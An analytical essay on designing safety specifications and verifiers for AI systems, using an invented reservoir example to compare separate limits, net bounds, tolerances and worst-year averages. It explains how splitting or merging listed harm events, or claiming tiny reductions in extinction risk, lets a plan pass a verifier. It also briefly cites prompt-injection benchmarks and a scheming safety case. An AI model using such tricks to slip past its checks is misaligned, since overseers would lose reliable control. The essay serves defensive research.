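They begin with the unforeseeable effects of everyday actions. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers and so, like the lifted finger in Naiff and Goel's example, changes which children are born. The drive is then a cause of everything those children do. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly 1 in 100 of those children will be involved in a fatal accident. Over the generations, one drive causes many deaths and probably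 prevents about as many.

The argument then relies on two common moral views. The first is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. The second is that the reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons to provide an equally large benefit. The second view explains why most people think it is wrong to run over someone on a narrow path to reach five others who would otherwise drown.

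MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate how these views apply under uncertainty with a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar, but it also saves somebody's life if the total is below the average and kills somebody otherwise. Someone who holds the two views should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, repeated many times. On these views, neither the groceries nor the lives the trip may save can justify the lives it may take, so it would be better to stay at home and move as little as possible.

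A safety verifier that compares simulated futures in pairs and counts only the harms is in the same position as the person with the dice. A verifier that compares distributions avoids this, because the distant deaths that a trip to the supermarket causes and prevents mostly cancel out. The remaining increases in risk are small and mostly foreseeable, like the risk from the engineer's drive to the dam. Nye had based a similar argument on chaos theory. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring, partly because chaotic systems can be disorderly in detail and orderly on a large scale. That large-scale order also makes comparing distributions useful.

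In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paralysis argument, one contributor defends a similar idea for morality in general. The contributor suggests that, in the sense that matters for blame, people cause an outcome by making it more likely than its alternatives. By this standard, a woman's schoolteacher is not a cause of her children's births, even if the children would never have been born without him.

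MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related reply, that an action is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. They cite a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a town could buy an ambulance with an on-board AI that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among the patients inside than it would prevent. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be impermissible for the town to use it.

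A limit on each person's total risk would accept the ambulance. A no-increase rule that lists "an ambulance runs over a pedestrian" as its own event would reject it, which agrees with their intuition. The case also gives some reason to distrust the coin toss at the reservoir. If good odds for everyone do not justify what the ambulance later does, a lottery that worsens the odds for the valley is harder to justify. But the comparison is loose, because the ambulance kills a particular person in its path, while the high water only makes a disaster more likely.

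Other replies try to reduce the number of harms for which a person is responsible. One is that we don't do harm if it comes about through somebody else's free choice, but then an arms dealer could sell weapons to a murderous dictator without doing any harm. Another is that we don't do harm if it comes about through a long and obscure chain of causes. In response, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, with a button on top that is certain to cause the death of a particular member of the audience. Whoever presses the button kills that person, however little anyone understands the box.

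Sitting still may also do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of another person and she can't breathe, you kill her by not moving. Because of this case, MacAskill and Mogensen are unsure whether their argument implies that we must stay still, although they expect it would imply something almost as unappealing. A specification has the same problem when a car approaches a curve, because the car may crash if its controller does nothing.

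*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post about the argument, describes the philosopher David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might apply only to harms that a person intends or uses as a means. A driver on the way to the shops intends none of the distant deaths. According to the post, this is probably not enough for most deontologists, who also object to running over one person as a side effect of rescuing five. The suggestion would also help little in the reservoir case, because the AI doesn't intend the dam to fail. Only a comparison of harms and benefits would remain, which is close to a net bound.

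MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected benefits are on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms and can outweigh them. They admit that this is extraordinarily demanding. It also lets a large enough benefit justify a harm, which separate limits were meant to prevent.

### Allowing small increases

The obvious fix is to give the specification a small positive tolerance. If the engineer's drive to the dam adds a 1 in 5 million chance of a fatal accident (another invented figure), a tolerance of 1 in 1 million for road accidents would allow the inspection. A tolerance can work here because comparing distributions has already removed most of the distant effects. It would do little to help the person in the paralysis argument, because their actions are almost certain to cause deaths eventually.

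The tolerance can't be the same for every event. MacAskill and Mogensen make this point against the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that we may normally ignore effects we cannot foresee. Suppose "unforeseeable" means less likely than some fixed threshold, and pressing a button for a modest benefit has a chance just below that threshold of killing one person. You are about to press it when you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Surely you should reconsider, even though the threshold rule allows you to ignore the risk in both cases.

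A uniform tolerance has the same defect in the invented reservoir example. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year would just allow the high water level, which adds one expected death a year from dam failure. It would rule out an action that raised a single worker's chance of death by 2 in 10,000, even though that action adds only 1/5,000 as many expected deaths.

We could instead make each tolerance smaller in proportion to the number of people the event would kill. Suppose no action may add more than 0.01 expected deaths a year through any one event. The tolerance is then 1 in 1 million for dam failure, 1 in 30,000 for blackouts and 1 in 100 for an accident that kills one person. The engineer's drive is well within its tolerance, but the high water level adds 100 times the risk allowed for dam failure.

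But this brings back the severity weights that separate limits were meant to avoid. An error in the weights matters less here than in a net bound, since it can make a tolerance too generous or too strict but can't allow a more dangerous dam in exchange for fewer blackouts. How much harm a tolerance allows also depends on how finely the specification divides events and how many actions use the tolerance. A hundred actions that each raised the risk of dam failure by 1 in 1 million would together add as much risk as the high water level.

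A tolerance also allows lotteries. Under a strict no-increase rule, the AI couldn't give the high water level any chance. With a tolerance of 1 in 1 million, it could choose high water with a probability of 1 in 100, which would use up the tolerance exactly. The requirement that every action pass on its own would prevent this, because the high water level fails no matter how unlikely the AI is to choose it.

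## What follows if only total expected harm is limited?

A net bound multiplies each event's probability by a severity weight and limits the sum to C. C can be a fixed number or the value of the same sum at the baseline. With the baseline value, an action passes if its weighted increases in probability total no more than its weighted decreases. At the invented reservoir, with deaths as the weights, high water passes because expected deaths are half a death a year below the limit.

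### The case for a single limit

The argument for a net bound is that fewer people die. If 1,000 reservoirs faced the same choice, keeping the water high at all of them would save 500 lives a year on average. Those lives would be lost if separate limits ruled out the high level. If C is low enough, a net bound requires the better plan. With C at 3.5, high water passes and the present level fails. If C is lowered until only one plan passes, that plan is the one with the lowest expected harm.

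The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging social choices as if nobody knew which person they would turn out to be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 2,020,000 people in the valley and the city would have a 1.98 in a million chance of dying from a dam failure or blackout each year at the present water level, and 1.73 in a million with high water, so she would choose high water. But the people in the valley know where they live, so fairness between the two groups is a separate question.

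A net bound also avoids paralysis. The engineer's drive to inspect the dam had a 1 in 5 million chance of killing someone. A net bound permits the drive if the inspection lowers the chance of dam failure by as little as 1 in 50 billion.

Expected-cost limits in safe reinforcement learning can work the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes the usual version, which limits one cumulative cost. If that cost adds together different kinds of harm, the limit is a net bound.

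### The break-even weight

High water raises the yearly probability of a dam failure by 0.0001 and lowers that of a blackout by 0.005. The decrease is 50 times the increase, so high water passes only if one dam failure counts for no more than 50 blackouts. If harm is measured in deaths, a dam failure counts for about 33 blackouts (10,000 deaths against 300), which meets this condition.

That isn't a wide margin. If a dam failure killed more than 15,000 people, or a blackout fewer than 200, the ratio would exceed 50 and the verifier would reject the plan. Harm other than death matters too. Half of the valley's 20,000 people would survive a dam failure, but they might lose their homes and most of the people they know. If we counted each survivor's loss as half a death, the dam's weight would rise to 15,000 and the ratio would be exactly 50. But a blackout also harms people it doesn't kill,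 and counting each of the city's 2 million residents as losing 1/20,000 of a life would raise its weight to 400 and lower the ratio to 37.5.

One could also think that a disaster that kills 10,000 people at once is worse than 10,000 separate deaths. A simple way to express this is to set each catastrophe's weight to its number of deaths raised to a power g. Every death counts the same if g is 1, but deaths in larger disasters count for more if g is greater than 1. The verdict on the reservoir changes at a g of about 1.12. One dam failure counts as much as 67 blackouts when g is 1.2, and as much as 1,111 when g is 2.

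### Do people think large accidents are worse?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to preventing the first, but a net bound weighted by deaths treats all three as equally bad and would let an AI replace the third with the first.

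Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed surveys that asked people to make choices like this. They call a person catastrophe-averse if, between two options with the same expected number of deaths, she prefers the one whose death toll varies less. Of the 19 results they list, 3 show catastrophe aversion, 3 are mixed, and 13, including Sunstein's own survey, show the opposite preference.

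Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. Other researchers have estimated g directly by asking people to adjust one gamble until it seemed as bad as another. Most answers implied a g below 1. A related experiment on road accidents gave an estimate of 0.84, which would make a dam failure at the invented reservoir count for only 19 blackouts.

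So the survey evidence mostly favours the high water level, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. The answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble, but when the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option.

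The kind of accident also seems to matter. A study of power generation found aversion to large nuclear accidents, and a dam failure may be more like a nuclear accident than like a car crash. In another study, 22 senior French officials were strongly averse to large accidents.

Some of the results may reflect a concern for fairness rather than an attitude to the size of accidents. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a limited amount of serum among 100 islanders at risk from a disease. Everyone could get the same small dose, or half could get a double dose and the rest nothing. The expected number of deaths was ten either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable. But the participants' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost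 perfectly, so they were probably trying to be fair.

Another explanation is that people can't feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. That may explain a g below 1, but it is a poor reason to put one in a specification, because the ten-thousandth victim of a flood loses as much as the first.

### A reason to count every death equally

Rheinberger and Treich also point out that catastrophe-sensitive welfare measures can conflict with the Pareto principle, the principle that an option is better if it is better for everyone. For example, a hypothetical town of 1,000 people might have to choose between two plans. Under the first, there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies together. Under the second, exactly 50 residents, chosen at random, die each year. With g at 2, the first plan scores 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000, and the second scores 50², or 2,500. The second plan therefore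 looks better, even though every resident is five times as likely to die under it.

A g below 1 causes the opposite problem. When g is 0.84, a 2% chance of everybody dying scores 6.6, and the certain death of 10 random residents scores 6.9. The rule selects the first plan because its score is lower, even though it gives everyone twice the risk of dying. Of these powers, only g = 1 ensures that the rule never selects a plan that makes everybody more likely to die.

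This seems a good reason to start from a g of 1. A specification can still give a dam failure extra weight for harm to survivors or the loss of a whole community, as long as it counts that harm explicitly. If only deaths are counted for blackouts, the extra harm at the reservoir would have to be equivalent to more than 5,000 deaths to change the verdict.

### Who sets the weights?

Regulators already use severity weights. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, which corresponds to setting g to 1. The US Environmental Protection Agency put that value at about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Several European countries also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. If the limit has a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and with a slope of 2 it must be a hundred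 times as rare. A slope above 1 reflects an aversion to large accidents. But these limits cap accidents of each size separately rather than adding them up, so the slope can't simply be copied into a net bound.

Rheinberger and Treich complain that these standards have little theoretical basis, but the weights in many technical decisions have even less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe was proved to exceed three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up. Kent wants people to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and he wants the debate to include experts who have no stake in the experiment.

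An AI developer could instead try to learn the weights by showing people pairs of simulated futures and asking which is worse. A common statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each future a harm score and assumes that people are more likely to prefer the less harmful future when the difference in scores is larger. Li and colleagues argue that this method ranks futures well but can get the absolute scores wrong. Real harm often has a heavy tail, because one accident, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, makes further accidents more likely. The fitted scores tend to be distributed more symmetrically, so they understate the average harm, and an unsafe system can seem to meet its limit.

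A ranking isn't enough in the reservoir example. If everybody says that a dam failure is worse than a blackout, it could still be 10 times as bad or 100 times as bad, and the verdict changes at 50. People would have to compare a dam failure with 40 or 60 blackouts.

Li and colleagues' remedy adds a margin to the training objective, which pushes the learned costs of unsafe futures further above the threshold. They prove that the margin gives the learned costs a heavier tail. The proof doesn't show that the tail is heavy enough, and someone still has to choose the margin.

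### Limiting the average of the worst years

A specification could limit the average harm in the worst outcomes instead of changing the weights. This average is called conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall in finance. To calculate it, the verifier ranks the simulated years by death toll, keeps the worst years up to a chosen share of the total, and averages their tolls.

If each event occurs exactly as often as its probability implies over 10,000 simulated years at the invented reservoir, the worst 1% of years at the present water level are one with a dam failure and 99 with a blackout, for an average of 397 deaths a year. With high water, the worst 100 years are two with a dam failure, 50 with a blackout and 48 without a disaster, for an average of 350 deaths a year. High water therefore meets a limit set at the present average.

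At the present water level, the worst 0.1% of years (ten years) include one dam failure and nine blackouts, with an average of 1,270 deaths a year. At the high water level, they include two dam failures and eight blackouts, with an average of 2,240 deaths a year, so the high level fails the test. Preventing 50 blackouts doesn't lower this average, because more than enough blackouts remain to fill the other eight of the ten worst years.

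| Invented reservoir: share of worst years | Average deaths, present level | Average deaths, high level | Does high water pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 1% | 397 | 350 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1,270 | 2,240 | No |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, as a tie |

The verdict changes at a share of about 0.84%. It changes back at 0.01%, because the single worst year is a dam failure at either water level, and the measure leaves out the second failure at the high level. So even a specification written by someone who cares only about the very worst outcomes can fail to account for a doubling of their probability.

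Whoever picks the share therefore decides how much blackouts count, just as they would by picking the weights. The choice between 1% and 0.1% looks technical, and people in the valley might not notice that it determines whether the water rises. The measure also needs the total death toll in each simulated future, which the risk vector doesn't contain. Smaller shares leave fewer simulated disasters for estimating the average.

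### Extreme severities

A net bound works poorly if one event is vastly worse than the others. Kent discusses fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this bound safe and stringent. But with 6 billion people then alive, it allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent calculates that the probability would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to be consistent with existing radiation policy, even if future generations are given no value.

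The physicists' number was only an upper bound, and there were good theoretical arguments that the real risk was far smaller. But a verifier checking a bound on net expected harm needs some number for the risk, and for an event this severe, that number will often determine the result.

Suppose the specification for the invented reservoir also listed human extinction, with a weight of 8 billion deaths. A 1 in 16 billion increase in the yearly chance of extinction would then cancel out the half a death a year that high water prevents, and no simulation of a river could rule out such an increase. Conversely, an AI could offset 10,000 deaths, as many as a dam failure causes, by claiming to have lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000.

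A larger weight makes this worse, and it isn't obvious how large the weight should be. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, estimated the loss from human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He used a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. Others have argued that his total is much too small. With an infinite weight, any increase in the chance of extinction would outweigh everything else. If every plan carried some chance of extinction, they would all have infinite expected harm, and the verifier couldn't compare them.

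Dalrymple and colleagues exclude evaluations without an upper bound from safety specifications. They reason that if an AI can always reach a higher score, it can never completely satisfy the specification, so it would stay under pressure to optimise.

A net bound with a finite list of events and finite weights meets this requirement, because the sum always lies between zero and the total of the weights. A count of all the deaths an action might ever cause doesn't meet it if there is no limit on the number of future people. But the requirement doesn't solve the problem at the reservoir, because a weight of 8 billion is finite and still dominates the sum.

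The specification could cap the weights, for example at 1 million deaths. Canceling out the benefit of high water would then take a 1 in 2 million increase in the chance of extinction, which is closer to a probability people could argue about. But the cap would count a disaster that kills 1 million people as equal to one that kills everybody, so an AI could replace the first with the second without raising the calculated harm. It seems better to take extinction out of the sum and give it a separate limit.

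### Averting several catastrophes at once

A sum with fixed weights also assumes that an event is equally bad whatever else happens. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this assumption can be wrong for catastrophes large enough to affect a whole economy.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen later unless society pays to avert them. Each would halve consumption, the total that people have to live on. Under the example's assumptions, society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption, both now and later, to avert one of them. To avert both, it would give up 60% rather than 80%, because giving up the first 40% makes people poorer, and further losses hurt more when people are poorer.

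Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35%. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, because 40% is more than 35%. Martin and Pindyck calculate a welfare of −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Society should therefore avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which.

A verifier that compared each project separately with doing nothing would approve both. If it waited until society had paid for the first project and then checked the second, it would reject the second, which would by then be worth only 33%. Checking both as a package wouldn't solve the problem, because the package is better than doing nothing and so would pass a limit set at the baseline's value, even though one project alone would be better.

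A linear sum can also go wrong in this example. Measured in welfare at the later date, the first catastrophe does 1 unit of damage and the second does 2, because it strikes people who are already poor. A single weight per event can't represent this, so the specification would have to list "both catastrophes happen" as an event with its own weight.

In their full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can recur, and the benefits of preventing them do add up if they are measured in welfare rather than as the share of consumption people would pay. A linear sum with the right weights can therefore still be used to compare harms in this model. The costs of prevention, however, combine by multiplication. A safety specification that limits only harm leaves those costs out, so it can't be used to judge whether a set of precautions is worth its cost.

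Because of this, society can't choose the best projects one at a time. Another of the paper's examples has three catastrophes. Averting the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, and averting each of the others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first, but averting just the second and third would be best.

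Martin and Pindyck also tried their method on seven real threats, using numbers they call speculative. The results depended on η, which measures how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. With η at 2, society should avert five of the threats but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In their figures, a climate catastrophe is a tenth as likely as a bioterrorist attack but much more severe, so a higher η favours preventing it, much as a higher g favours the valley over the city. They regard η as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value.

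This matters little for a single reservoir. Martin and Pindyck give a dam that prevents local flooding as an example of a project small enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But many small projects can add up to a large one. If η is 2, and averting each of many small catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only about 17 of them. By the same formula, averting 50 would leave society worse off than averting none, although each of the 50 projects would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

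## How does the list of harmful events change the verdict?

Separate limits and net bounds both need a list of harm events, and one can divide the same harm into events in many ways. So far, the list for the invented reservoir has two entries, dam failure and blackout. Someone who wanted the high water level approved could make it satisfy separate limits by rewriting the list, without changing the dam or the simulations.

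### Splitting and merging

With high water, the dam has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, which exceeds a ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000. Suppose the dam has ten sections, each equally likely to be the one that fails, and the list names a breach at each section as a separate event. Each breach then has a probability of 2 in 100,000, so all ten fall below the ceiling, even though the danger to the valley hasn't changed.

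Splitting also defeats a limit that allows small increases in probability. Suppose no event's probability may rise by more than 5 in 100,000. High water breaks this limit when dam failure is listed as one event, because the probability of dam failure rises by 10 in 100,000. When each section's failure is listed separately, each probability rises by only 1 in 100,000, so high water passes. Splitting can't defeat a rule that allows no increase at all, because if the parts don't overlap and none becomes more likely, the whole can't become more likely either.

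A no-increase rule can instead be weakened by merging events. Suppose the list has only one event, "any mass-fatality accident". Its yearly probability is 1.01% at the present level and 0.52% with high water, so high water passes. A dam failure then counts as no worse than a blackout. If the AI ended blackouts completely, the rule would let the chance of dam failure rise to 1.01% a year, about 100 times today's. At that limit, expected deaths would rise from 4 to 101 a year, far above a net bound of 4.0.

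| Invented reservoir: does high water pass? | Dam failure and blackout | Ten breaches and blackout | Any mass-fatality accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000 on dam events, 1 in 100 on blackouts | No | Yes | Depends on the new ceiling |
| No increase over the present level | No | No | Yes |
| At most 4.0 expected deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the weights are consistent |

High water passes if the merged event's ceiling is the sum of the two old ones, 1.015%, but even the present level fails if the merged event keeps the dam's ceiling.

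Splitting a harmful event into several does not change a weighted sum, because the parts add up to the whole. With a weight of 10,000 deaths on each of the ten breaches, the total is still 2.0 expected deaths a year. This holds only if the breaches do not overlap. Otherwise, the victims of a flood that broke two sections at once would be counted twice.

Merging events is harder to guard against, because the average death toll of the merged accident depends on the plan. It is 396 at the present water level but 673 with high water, where more of the accidents are dam failures. A fixed weight of 396 would put expected deaths with high water at 2.1 instead of 3.5. To keep the weights consistent, the verifier has to recalculate the average for each plan. It can do this by counting the deaths in every simulated future, which makes the list of events unnecessary.

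A penalty can also combine different harms into one measure. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. It would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste.

### Harm per step and harm per run

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, measured what happens when a limit divides harm by the number of steps. They study AI agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email. In their opening example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Together, these actions leak private data, but a check that looks at one action at a time can miss it.

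A limit can fail even if the check recognises the harmful action. One harmful action in a run of 20 is a rate of 5%, so a 5% limit would allow harm in every run. Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task while instructions hidden in the tools' responses are meant to redirect it. They replayed 984 recorded runs from each of two language models. A gate that limited the rate of harmful steps kept that rate within its budget, but the share of runs with harm exceeded the budget. At three of the four settings shown, this share was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). This gate also used less of each run's history than the gates they compared it with, so counting steps rather than runs may not be the only reason it did worse.

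Their own method limits the chance that any harm occurs before the gate stops a run. It covers five categories of harm, including privacy leaks and harmful financial actions. Its main version merges them into one yes-or-no variable, which solves the splitting problem. As a result, a run with one minor harm counts as much as a run with harms in all five categories.

A legal threshold can also divide harm into incidents too small to count. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, has a trigger of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same figure as a reference point for the yearly expected harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Most of that harm comes from many small attacks, none of which would come close to the trigger.

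### One variable for all harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a verifier for cases where nobody knows which model of the world is right. It represents harm by a variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Each candidate model, or theory, gives a probability that H = 1 after a proposed action. The aim is to find a number that the true probability is unlikely to exceed, and reject the action if that number is above a threshold.

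The verifier starts with a prior weight for each theory. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The method then looks for a theory that is pessimistic but still plausible. Averaging the theories' harm probabilities by their posterior weights isn't safe, because the true theory may have little weight. Using the most pessimistic theory would be safe but would block almost everything.

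Suppose the reservoir's figure of 2 in 10,000 for dam failure at high water were an average over three theories (again invented), and H meant only dam failure.

| Invented theory of the dam | Posterior weight | Chance of failure, in 10,000 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Worn | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Cracked | 0.05 | 11 | 0.55 |

The simpler bound takes the theory with the largest product in the last column. Here that is the worn dam, so the bound is 3 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true probability is no higher than this bound once there is enough data, provided that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the true theory has some prior weight. By then the true theory has the largest posterior weight, so any theory whose product is at least as large must give at least as high a probability of harm. But the proof doesn't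 establish how much data is enough, and if the dam is cracked, 3 in 10,000 is far too low.

The other bound also works when observations depend on each other, for example when the AI's earlier actions affect what it sees later. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.1, the verifier drops the cracked-dam theory and the bound is 3 in 10,000. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three theories and the bound is 11 in 10,000.

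If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, this bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If each theory of the dam started with a weight of one third, an α of 0.01 would be small enough for a 95% guarantee, but an α of 0.1 would be too large even for a 70% guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues tried these bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. With a small α, the verifier rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Even a verifier given the true theory, included for comparison, allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% for each pull, since 25 pulls at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Treating every pull as a separate event is another case of splitting.

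### What a single H permits

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of H to the designer. If H means any catastrophe, it combines all catastrophes and counts them equally. With a threshold of 1% a year, the verifier would reject the present water level at the invented reservoir (1.01%) and accept the high one (0.52%), even if all its probabilities were exact. The lower risk of blackouts would offset the doubled risk of dam failure, although nobody had decided to allow offsets.

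Being cautious about the meaning of H doesn't help. Suppose some theories count a blackout as harm and others count only dam failure. The broader reading gives a higher probability of harm at both water levels, so a cautious verifier uses it for both. The change in the risk of dam failure then hardly affects the result.

However, the method doesn't require a single harmful event H. The guarantee for dependent observations relies on the true theory being among those the verifier keeps, so the same set of theories gives a valid bound for every event they describe. A designer could therefore set separate limits for dam failure and blackouts without losing any confidence.

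A designer could also build severity into H, because the framework allows H to be 1 with a probability that depends on the outcome. If that probability were 1 for a dam failure and 0.03 for a blackout, matching the ratio of deaths, the chance of H would be 4.0 in 10,000 at the present level and 3.5 in 10,000 with high water. This is the net bound divided by 10,000.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still uses one harmful event, H, chosen by the designer. The proposed system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H too much compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Doubling the probability of a rare event adds about 0.69 to its log-odds, however small the probability was.

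This makes the limit hard to evade by splitting one event into several. High water doubles the probability of a breach at each of the ten sections, so the log-odds of a breach rise by as much for each section as for the whole dam. But merging events can still hide an increase in risk. If high water doubled the risk of dam failure and left the risk of blackouts unchanged, the log-odds of the merged event, "any mass-fatality accident", would rise by only 0.01.

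The 2026 paper leaves open the choice of H, which it describes as a normative question. Its main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, whichever H the designer picks. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

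*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) avoids choosing a list of harmful events. It describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when acting looks risky, and proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given low-complexity event before a mentor has. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, and it ends for an event once a mentor has triggered it.

### Measuring every change

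Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had gone to the opposite extreme from a single H. They doubted that anyone could list in advance all the harms a powerful AI might do, so they proposed penalising any large change. Their measure describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each possible combination of values, V, is one cell. The penalty is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any cell:

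R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

The AI then maximises the score for its ordinary goal minus a constant times R. The designer bounds the goal's score so that a huge success can't outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

Because R uses absolute values, it penalises a fall in the probability of a disaster as much as an equal rise. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a low-impact AI would refuse to help deflect an asteroid. In their workaround, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser, assuming that the other AI is switched off. Under that assumption the laser would probably miss, so each AI calculates that its own impact will be small.

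With just three cells at the invented reservoir, high water changes the probability of dam failure by +0.0001, blackout by −0.005 and neither by +0.0049. R is therefore 0.005, all of it from the blackouts that high water prevents. Preventing blackouts can't offset the risk to the dam, but that risk doesn't add to the penalty either. The chance of dam failure could rise from 1 to 51 in 10,000 without increasing R.

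Splitting cells weakens R further. If every cell had a probability of at most one in a million whether the AI was on or off, R could never exceed one in a million, however much the AI changed the world. An AI that steered the world into one particular cell would still stand out, but one that caused many different kinds of damage might not. Adding up the absolute differences would fix this, because splitting a cell can never reduce their sum. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work. They also warn that many AIs could together have a large impact even if each has a small one, which amounts to splitting the harm between AIs.

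In 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* reported no known concrete method that compared probabilities in this way. The closest later proposal in Naiff and Goel's review, which they consider very similar, is a 2022 penalty based on the distance between lists of features. They also describe relative reachability, which penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. It ignores changes that make states easier to reach, so those changes can't offset losses.

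### Rules for fixing the list

One safeguard is to settle the list before anyone proposes an action. Yu and colleagues do this with their five categories, and their guarantee depends on it. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found neither a formal definition of severe harm nor a classification of harms in the safety case it examined. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, are not severe. By that standard, blackouts could drop off the reservoir's list if they became common.

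Settling the list early prevents people from tailoring it to a particular action, but the list may be badly divided or incomplete from the start. For example, it might include dam failure but not an AI flooding the valley by opening the gates. People therefore need to be able to add events later, and the verifier should keep detailed records so that they can.

*agent-risk* (2026) gives an example of why the level of detail in a log matters. Suppose a log records whether harm occurred in a run but not when, and a new rule would stop every run at the second step. The rule would prevent none of the harm if the harm always came at the first step, and all of it if the harm always came at the third, but the log would be the same in both cases.

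A direct answer to splitting is to scale the ceilings so that they add up to the original one. If the ceiling for dam failure is 1.5 in 10,000, each of the ten sections could have a ceiling of 1.5 in 100,000. High water then exceeds the ceiling at every section. This works even if several sections can fail together, because the chance that at least one section fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the same inequality to combine three kinds of failure into one total.

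However, equal shares can be too strict. If nine sections each had a 0.5 in 100,000 chance of failing and the tenth had a 6 in 100,000 chance, the whole dam would have a 1.05 in 10,000 chance, well within its ceiling, but the tenth section would exceed its own ceiling. Scaling also doesn't prevent merging. Treating dam failure and blackouts as one event, with their ceilings added together, lets high water pass.

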